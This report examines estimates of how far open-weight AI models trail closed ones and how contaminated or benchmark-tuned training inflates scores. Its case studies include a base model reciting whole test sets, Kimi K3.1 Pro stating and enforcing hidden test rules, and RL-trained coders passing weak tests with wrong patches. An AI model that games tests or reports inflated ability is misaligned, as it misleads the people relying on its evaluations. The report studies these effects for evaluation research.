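The best-known figures come from these indexes. Another figure, from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is instead based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

| Estimate | Measure | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average time between the two frontiers; statistical ties count as a match | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
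| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | Average over every day; statistical ties count as a match | 4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | 18 measures from Artificial Analysis | Average across measures, month by month | Just under 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Distance between fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Lag on the day of release | About 2 to 6 months |

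Much of the disagreement comes from the treatment of near misses. In its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the random samples. Requiring a higher score outright would increase the lag from four months to six. Under the 5% rule, greater uncertainty in the scores makes it easier for an open-weight model to count as having caught up, which shortens the estimated lag.

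The measured lag can depend on whether close scores count as a tie. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate treated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (128) as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130), the best closed model of July 2024, which made the lag zero. Raschka does not allow for ties and puts the same model 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months to four, but the earlier estimate had a wide interval and Epoch changed its method in between. Raschka's lags at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. These are too few releases to establish a trend, particularly when the result depends on which company published last.

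Some observers adjust their lag estimates for benchmarks they distrust. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026 that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, compared with about three on Raschka's index. Mowshowitz expected K3 to do worse in practice than on tests, so his estimate partly reflects how much he trusts the scores.

### Which open-weight models METR has measured

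Mozilla took its data from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, which it calls the time horizon. Mozilla fitted trends to these results and found that closed models could handle tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours. It estimated that open-weight models reach the same level 4.4 months later.

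METR has measured few open-weight models. The update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and, in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking. It lists no newer open-weight model up to its May 2026 entry, though METR warns against treating the list as complete. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and the forum user louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, found no Chinese model among the results for the new set. Unless Mozilla had figures from elsewhere, it extrapolated its trend for open-weight models in September 2026 from models that were at least nine months old and predated Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

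The last direct measurement also showed a lag longer than 4.4 months. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* gives Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. Poor hosting may account for part of the difference, since METR runs open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to keep its private tasks.

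Mozilla calculated that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month and disappear by the summer of 2027. But METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time for the leading public models at about 3.6 months. If that is right, open-weight models improving at the rate Mozilla calculated are not catching up.

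Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's figure agrees with Epoch AI's four months. The two figures are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the tests in the ECI. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### What a lag in months hides

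If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months represents a growing gap in capability. Mowshowitz had this in mind when he wrote of K3 that "the months are denser now". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cites a doubling time of about seven months for time horizons between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as an open-weight model could. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about 2.2 times as long.

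It is uncertain how much progress has accelerated outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that it may not extend to work whose results are hard to check. Epoch AI's two lag estimates do not show an acceleration. The average gap was 7 ECI points, or 3.5 months, in the first estimate and 8 points, or four months, in the second. Both equal two points per month, though the comparison is rough because the method changed between estimates.

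All these estimates also measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Laboratories test models before releasing them and keep some unreleased for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch AI's data, for example, list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no ECI score. If a laboratory had a capability three months before releasing it, the lag behind that laboratory's best work is three months longer than the published figure. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so this does not prove that the gap between the laboratories is wider. But someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has to wait for the weights, while a closed laboratory can learn of a danger as soon as it tests its own model. The useful interval for planning therefore runs from that first test, which public leaderboards do not record, to the release of the weights.

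The lag figures also apply only to users who can run the best open-weight model or rent it from a host. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Someone with modest hardware who wants to avoid a host's monitoring faces a longer lag than any of the headline figures.

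## Test questions and answers that leak into training data

The lag estimates are based on treating every correct answer as equal evidence of ability, but a model may answer a question from memory if the question was in its training data. Researchers call it contamination when training data contain a benchmark's questions or answers, word for word or reworded. This can happen without the developer knowing.

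A model can score highly on a benchmark by memorizing the test. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small, old language models directly on the test sets of HELM-lite, a public suite of ten tests in subjects such as law, medicine, translation and mathematics. In one series of runs, they trained each model on nine of the tests and left out the tenth. A model with 69 million parameters beat the best score on the public leaderboard in all nine. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it scored 88.5%, against 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On OpenBookQA, the test it had not seen, it scored zero, although random guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

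The experiment was a deliberate worst case. Hasan and colleagues trained some models on the same test questions up to 100 times, and the models could do almost nothing else. In a large commercial model's training data, leaked questions are mixed in with trillions of words of other text, and the model has real abilities. Its score therefore partly reflects those abilities, and it is hard to estimate how much contamination adds.

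### How test items get into training data

The simplest way for test questions and answers to leak into training data is through the web. A benchmark's makers publish them, and other people copy them into tutorials, papers and their own projects. Model developers' crawlers then collect these pages. Filters for low-quality text are unlikely to remove them, since a list of questions with correct answers looks like good training material.

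Code repositories can leak answers even if nobody copies the benchmark. The tasks in SWE-bench come from real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects, and the reference answer to each is the fix that the project's own programmers wrote. That fix is in the project's history and usually in later versions of the program, and the release notes may describe it. A model developer could therefore remove every copy of SWE-bench from its data and still train on the answers. To avoid them, it would have to leave out widely used software such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. Developers want more of this material because it teaches models how programmers work. According to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, the Chinese company Baidu trained ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on crawled web pages and code, plus bug reports, proposed code changes, code reviews and verified fixes.

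Developers also train on text written by other models. If a developer asks a strong model for thousands of school mathematics problems, and that model has memorised a benchmark, some of the problems it writes may be benchmark problems with the names and wording changed.

Reinforcement learning can leak the contents of a test to a model that never reads it. A public benchmark for agents supplies everything this training needs: tasks, a computer environment for each task, and automated tests of the result. If a developer trains on those tasks, the model attempts each one many times and earns a reward when the tests pass. For example, if a hidden test rejects any piece of music in which the bass goes below a certain note, attempts with a lower bass earn nothing, so the model learns to avoid those notes even though its instructions never mention them.

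### Why filters miss reworded copies

Before training, developers usually try to remove test questions from their data. A common filter splits each question into overlapping runs of words, perhaps 13 words long, and deletes any document that contains one of them. This catches exact copies but can miss reworded questions. For example, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, includes a question about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. A problem about a curtain that needs two rolls of green cloth and half as many of grey has the same solution but shares no long run of words with the original. The filter would also miss a translation into Chinese. Searching for shorter runs would catch more copies, but it would also delete many unrelated problems, because school mathematics questions share many stock phrases.

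Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. This fails when someone copies the questions without the string, and it cannot help with a bug fix that was on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, that searching model output for exact text can miss memorised test items. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same 164 programming problems, but their reference solutions can differ. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the HumanEval problems with the exact reference solution. For HumanEval+, it wrote out 98.8% of the problem descriptions, but only 6.1% together with that version's exact solution. The model had plainly memorised the problems and a set of solutions, but the HumanEval+ search missed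 most of those solutions because they differed slightly from the reference ones.

### Fresh questions, recitation and likelihood

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. One approach is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the benchmark's and see whether the model scores lower on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. The latest version of the paper reports drops in accuracy of up to 8%, though the leading closed models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, quote an earlier figure of up to 13% for models in the Phi and Mistral families, which are mostly open-weight.

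A twin test measures how many points a model loses on unfamiliar questions, which is what leaderboard readers most want to know, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the drop. The new questions may be slightly harder than the old ones, and a model can show the same drop if it trained on many similar exercises but none of the test items. MaxxBench, which alters familiar coding tasks, has the same ambiguity. For a model that scores about 80% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of two points but probably not a drop of eight.

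Another approach is to check whether a model can recite the test. The tester gives it the first half of a question and compares its continuation with the real second half. A long, exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question before if the text is hard to guess, but much of the second half may be predictable from the first. Matches can be misleading on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model that has just read one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. The four models in Qin and colleagues' study each "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including two that recited almost nothing else.

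A tester who can see a model's probabilities does not need it to recite anything. A language model gives a probability to each token in a text, based on the tokens before it. The average loss over a text of *n* tokens is

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

The loss is about 0.92 if the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 0.4, and about 0.11 if it typically gives 0.9. A much lower loss on a benchmark than on freshly written questions of the same kind suggests that the model has seen the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k. But a loss can also be low because the text is formulaic.

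The order of the questions allows a stricter test. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. If the model gives the published order a higher probability than each of 999 random ones, that would happen by luck only one time in a thousand. This is good evidence that the model trained on the file, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained.

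Failing to find contamination with any of these methods proves little. A model may have learned from a leaked question without being able to repeat it, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt. Cruz and Aji argue that any test that exists before training begins may have leaked. They propose an exam in which developers submit their models before anyone outside the organising committee sees the questions, and the organisers publish everything afterwards.

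### Closed models and SWE-bench Verified

Closed models have the same problem. In 2024, OpenAI and a team of software engineers selected 500 SWE-bench tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of coding ability for about a year and a half. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

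OpenAI first audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. Like the original vuls task, some had tests that required a detail the description did not mention, such as a function's name. A model that had memorized the original fix could supply the name, so a faulty test can reward memory more than skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

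OpenAI then looked for contamination in three closed models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description and the reference fix and had 15 turns to draw out details that the target model could only have learned from training. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the strongest cases. Each of the three models reproduced the reference fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct change, including its line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

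Cutting off internet access during a test, as Liu and Han and Dan and colleagues do, cannot stop a model from recalling answers it memorised in training, because they are already in its weights. OpenAI's results establish that all three developers had trained on some of the answers. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised, and its results do not show which model gained most or by how many points.

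OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from public code, so its answers can leak the same way when newer models train on newer copies of that code.

### Base models that write out whole test sets

Qin and colleagues found much more extensive recitation in some open-weight base models. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each of four base models a few solved examples followed by a test question, as is usual when testing such models, but switched off the signals that normally end an answer. Without those signals, a base model keeps writing questions and answers in the same format. They then searched the output for other items from the same test set, excluding anything that had been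 in the prompt. They counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched.

After ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in their published order, with the reference solutions and a misspelling of "example" from the original file. In one run on OpenBookQA, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the published ones completely. So much matching text could not be chance, and the order suggests that the model had trained on copies of the test files.

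| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA-Main leaked | Average score on 20 tests | Average if leaked items count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

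The last column gives what Qin and colleagues call the Anti-Hack score, on which ERNIE drops from first place to last. According to IT之家, Baidu had released the model on November 5 with a comparison against the same three rivals on 30 benchmarks. The leaks cast doubt on that comparison too.

But the Anti-Hack score marks a leaked question as wrong even if the model could have solved it without having seen it, so the score is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of ability. About half a point of the score each model loses also comes from WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of a leak. A less strict comparison uses ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not recite, which can be calculated from the published figures by removing the leaked questions from the total.

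| Test | ERNIE, all questions | ERNIE, recited questions | ERNIE, other questions | Other three models, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 88.4–95.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 71.7–85.3% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 76.1% | 50.2% | 47.5–50.9% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did about as well on the questions it did not recite, so the leak may have added little to its score. On GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference is 26 points, and ERNIE's lead over the other models disappears without the recited questions. This is expected, since memory helps most with questions a model would otherwise get wrong. The comparison is rough, because the recited questions may have been easier and ERNIE may have trained on the others too. Still, it suggests that ERNIE is a competent model with an inflated score, and that its true average is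 between 68.55 and 85.17.

The differences between the four models also suggest that developers can avoid much of this contamination. HumanEval has been on the web since 2021, and all four developers presumably crawled many of the same pages, yet DeepSeek's and Tencent's models recited less than a tenth of it. Baidu may have filtered its data less carefully, or it may have included collections of exercises that contained the tests. It is impossible to tell from the recitations alone whether the contamination was careless or deliberate.

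### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research, examines K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the benchmark that contributed most to Kimi's rise on the Intelligence Index. The benchmark gives a model a task description but not the tests that will grade its work. The tests are hidden from the model during the run, but anyone can download them. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of the report, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

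Qin and colleagues repeated part of the work with one attempt per task. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated a possible hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so in one. They also wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro then listed at least one possible hidden rule in 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 in six. For example, one task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

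Some of these matches could be good guesses. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, and a model with a lot of practice on automatically graded tasks may learn what graders tend to check. An automatic judge counted the matches and may have made mistakes. But K3 went through the same procedure, so its six tasks give some idea of how often guesses and errors produce a match. Guessing also doesn't explain why K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule after the task had changed.

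Because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, a leak in pretraining would probably have shown up in both models. Any leak more likely came from post-training, which may have included tasks or tests from Terminal-Bench or close copies of them. The tasks were probably available in time, since Terminal-Bench describes version 4.0 as an update of version 3.0 that repaired tasks, adjusted time and memory limits and removed tasks that had become too easy. None of this establishes what Moonshot trained on, or whether it knew that the material included the tests.

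If every attempt in which K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule succeeded only because the model knew that rule, a rough calculation puts its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score without that knowledge at 42.4%, down from 65.7%. That is close to the scores IT之家 lists for GLM-5.3 (41.8%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (42.3%), and still far above K3's 12.6%. Because the test makes up 10% of the index, the rise on the index would be about nine points instead of eleven. The true effect could be smaller, because the model would have passed some of those tasks anyway, or larger, because a model can use what it remembers without writing it down.

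### What contamination does to the comparison between open and closed models

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of a test's questions without having seen them and has memorised the answers to a random share *m* of all the questions. Its score will be *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). If a closed model can solve 80% and an open-weight model 60%, and each has memorised 30% of the answers, they will score 86% and 72%. The closed model still ranks higher, but its lead falls from 20 points to 14. If only the open-weight model has memorised answers, the lead falls to eight points, and if only the closed model has, it grows to 26.

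Nobody has measured whether open-weight models as a group are more contaminated than closed ones. In 2024, GSM1k results suggested that some open-weight families were more contaminated than the leading closed models. By early 2026, OpenAI had shown contamination in closed models from three companies, but it gave no rates and tested no open-weight models. Qin and colleagues tested only open-weight models and found that the loss ranged from 1.3 to 16.6 points. The developer's care with data therefore seems to matter a great deal.

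Lag estimates have a further bias that would exist even if all developers were equally careful. They compare an open-weight model with an older closed model, so the open-weight model's developer has had more time to pick up copies of the test. The resulting contamination tends to make the lag look shorter than it is. This bias is small for a benchmark that came out after both models finished training, and larger for one that became public after the closed model finished training but before the open-weight model did.

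Open-weight models are also probably overrepresented in published evidence of contamination, because outsiders can examine them more thoroughly. Anyone with enough hardware can run a published base model, prevent it from ending its answers, write the start of its reasoning and read the probability of every token. Baidu released ERNIE's base model in early November, and Qin and colleagues published their findings the same month. Closed developers seldom release base models, and their services generally do not show the probability a model assigns to text that the user supplies. OpenAI could still question its competitors' models through their public services, but that method depends on finding a prompt that reveals contamination. A shortage of similar findings about closed models is therefore weak evidence that their training data are cleaner.

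## Training for a benchmark's format and task type

Even without using any test questions, a developer can raise a model's score by more than its general ability has grown by training it on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, and critics of leaderboards call the more deliberate versions benchmaxxing. The model learns what kinds of question to expect, what form the answer takes and what the grader rewards, which raises its score even if it knows no more about the subject than before.

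### One question in three formats

OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, has a question about where fog is most likely. The options are a marsh, a tundra, the plains and a desert, and the correct answer is the marsh.

In the multiple-choice format, the tester labels the four options with letters, and the model has to reply "A". Besides knowing something about fog, the model has to compare the options and connect its choice to the right letter. A base model that has seen few exam papers may know that marshes are foggy but still fail to give the right letter. Small models are especially prone to favouring the letter A, whatever the question. Such a model would get the fog question right by luck, and get it wrong if the tester moved the marsh to D.

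In the cloze format, the tester shows the model the question without the options and measures the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as the next piece of text. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to answer with a letter. An open question removes the options from the test altogether. The model can no longer narrow down the answer by ruling out the desert, but "a river valley" is now also a reasonable answer, and someone has to judge whether to accept it.

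A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions may improve a great deal in the first format and hardly at all in the other two.

Longer tasks also have a standard format. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified includes only bug fixes that came with changes to the project's own tests. A model that practises on similar fixes can learn that there is always a fault, that changing the existing code will repair it, and that automatic tests will check the result. In real work, programmers often have to find out first whether there is a fault.

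A model trained on programming tasks also learns to satisfy weak tests, as well as to fix programs, because a wrong patch that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* audited three public collections of programming tasks used for reinforcement learning and found that nearly a third of the tasks accept a wrong patch. Removing these tasks or strengthening their tests improved the trained model's performance on tasks outside the training set.

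### Giving 56 models the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to measure how much of the progress in base models came from training for a benchmark's format and task type. They tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, using the same software and settings as Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard. They then compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after.

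They chose that date because developers' technical reports began around then to describe practices that could prepare a model for tests. Alibaba included instructions and answers in the pretraining data of its Qwen models. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared how different mixtures of training data affected benchmark scores. This last practice is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve writing test-like exercises, but developers who use it still choose the data that help most on the tests.

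Models with more training compute generally score higher, so the comparison has to allow for it. The researchers estimated each model's compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, and fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is compute and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. A model's accuracy stays at *r* until its compute passes the threshold *c*ₑ, then rises steadily with the logarithm of compute at rate α. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is random error. The important term is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

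Newer models scored an estimated 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of compute. They therefore seemed to use compute much more efficiently.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics exercises. This took very little compute compared with the original training. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was 0.5 points on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved far more, and some that had scored at the level of random guessing gained ten points or more. The newer models gained little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar material.

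As a check, the researchers deliberately created the same kind of advantage by training one set of copies of older models on the practice material for a single pass. These copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When both groups were then trained on further practice material, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

The correction can change which developer seems to make the best models. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, and EleutherAI's Pythia models did no better than chance. After it, scores in all three families depended mainly on compute and followed much the same trend. The correction also reduced the apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute to about a sixth of its original size.

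Practice also made some sudden jumps in ability disappear. Without it, older models scored near chance on MMLU until they reached about 10²² operations of training compute, and then improved quickly, a pattern researchers call emergence. After practice on 64,000 examples, the improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so MMLU could measure some of the ability of models trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

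### ARC and HellaSwag with lettered options

Leaked questions could also explain the newer models' lead. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two more benchmarks from the old leaderboard. ARC Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. The leaderboard scored both in the cloze format. The researchers also ran them as multiple-choice tests with lettered options, and ran MMLU in the cloze format.

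| Benchmark | Newer and older models' difference, cloze | Difference, multiple choice | Difference, multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |

None of the differences in the cloze column or the last column is statistically significant. (The 6.8 points for MMLU comes from a separate fit and differs slightly from the 7.3 above.)

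The cloze and multiple-choice formats use the same questions and correct answers, so if the newer models had memorised them, they should have had some advantage in both. They had almost none in the cloze format, but a large one when they had to choose a letter. The researchers conclude that newer models did better on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

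The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model that works through 600,000 mathematics exercises learns the format, but it probably also learns some mathematics. The older models may simply have caught up on a real skill that the newer ones already had. In that case the newer models' advantage was real, and the correction shows only that it was easy to copy. The comparison by date is also observational. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides test practice, and the researchers set out the assumptions that a causal interpretation requires.

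All these models predate the current leaderboard leaders. The largest was one-fortieth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the main comparison included no models trained to reason at length or act as agents. The researchers found similar effects in 36 instruction-following and chat models, so the problem extended beyond base models. But the study does not justify subtracting seven or nineteen points from a 2026 score.

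The correction is also hard to apply today. It requires enough practice material for every benchmark, which for an agent means thousands of tasks with working computer environments. It also requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to fine-tune the model for outsiders, which seriously hinders comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Hardt has since written a book about benchmarks, and according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

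### Synthetic exercises and the Inflation Score

Developers can now ask a strong model to write as many benchmark-like exercises as they want. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (2026), Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on the effect of training on such exercises. They trained models of several sizes with and without the exercises, and compared training on them with training directly on the test set.

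Their measure, the Inflation Score, uses a second test that demands the same ability as the benchmark but stays out of training. If *B* is accuracy on the benchmark and *H* is accuracy on the held-out test, the score is

(*B* − *H*) with the extra data − (*B* − *H*) without it.

Suppose a model scores 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the held-out test. After training on synthetic exercises, it scores 75% on the benchmark and 58% on the held-out test. The gap has grown from 2 points to 17, so the Inflation Score is 15 points. This is the part of the model's 25-point benchmark gain that did not appear on the held-out test. The score subtracts the original gap because one test may have been slightly harder to begin with.

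Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic exercises could inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test set. They also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which changes the setting of each story but keeps the structure of the solution. Models trained on benchmark-like material did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. Since both versions require the same reasoning, this suggests that the models had learned shortcuts tied to the usual GSM8K stories.

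The usual filters catch few of these exercises, because the exercises contain no copies of test questions. Thankaraj and colleagues had more success comparing gradients, which describe how a training example would change the model's weights. An exercise that pushes the weights in the same direction as a test question can be suspicious even if the two texts look different. Comparing gradients worked better than comparing the texts' meanings, but it still made mistakes and requires access to the weights and the training data.

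An outside audit for leaked questions can also miss the effect. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit whose inflation measure rose by 0.187 when models had trained on the test set, but was −0.012 for models that had trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions. That is the right result for an audit meant to catch leaks, but it means a model can prepare heavily for the test and still pass the audit.

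Thankaraj and colleagues found similar patterns in an audit of 46 released open-weight models, so the problem also occurs outside laboratory experiments. Because the audit included no closed models, it does not show whether open-weight or closed models are more affected.

### Familiar tasks with a changed requirement

Rewording a benchmark may not be enough to expose this kind of preparation. *CleanScore* cites a 2025 comparison of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that kept the questions' meaning made a significant difference across all the tests. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the task instead.

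MaxxBench adapts 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the answers are not in the projects' public history. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code and adds new reference solutions and tests to match. For example, a task might now require lowercase filenames. That is no harder for a programmer who reads the instructions, but an agent that uses the familiar solution will fail.

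The Los found that small changes to tasks sharply reduced the scores of many agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two open-weight models, using the same harness for both versions of the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 89 tasks. If the two versions were unrelated sets of tasks with one attempt at each, the standard error of K3.1 Pro's drop would be about six points. The real error is probably smaller, because each altered task is paired with its original and the models had several attempts. A drop of 15.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2.5-point difference between the two models' drops could easily be.

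As with GSM1k, the drop alone is not enough to identify its cause. A model trained before DeepSWE existed would be a useful control. If its score also fell by 15 points, the greater difficulty of the altered tasks would explain the drop.

Closed models can also look more alike on a familiar test than on a new one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier set of coding tasks with larger ones from more projects. Six leading models had scored within eight points of each other on the earlier tasks, but their scores on the new ones spanned nearly 22 points.

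Harder tasks alone would probably widen the gaps somewhat. The one-parameter model from item response theory gives a rough estimate of how much. If the new tasks were harder for every model by the same amount, each model's odds of success would fall by the same factor. In the last column below, that factor is calculated from Claude Opus 5.5's results and applied to the other models.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Expected on 2.0 if only difficulty had changed |
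|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 44.2% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 41.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 38.6% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 38.1% |

GPT-6 Astra did about as well as expected, and the other four fell 10 to 17 points short. Those four may have been better prepared for the older kind of task. But Cognition also graded more strictly and gave more weight to thoroughness, and the two strongest models may really be more thorough. The calculation is also rough, because a FrontierCode score combines several criteria and is not a simple pass rate. At the least, the near-tie on version 1.1 was a poor guide to how these models would do on bigger jobs. Closed models from Google and Meta were among those that fell furthest.

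### Tests that expire after one use

Another approach is to keep writing new tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArxivRoll, a system that does this automatically. The idea comes from the one-time pad, an encryption method that uses each key only once. Every six months, ArxivRoll generates a private test from new papers on the preprint site arXiv. After testing the models, the researchers publish the questions so that others can check the results, and never use them in a private test again.

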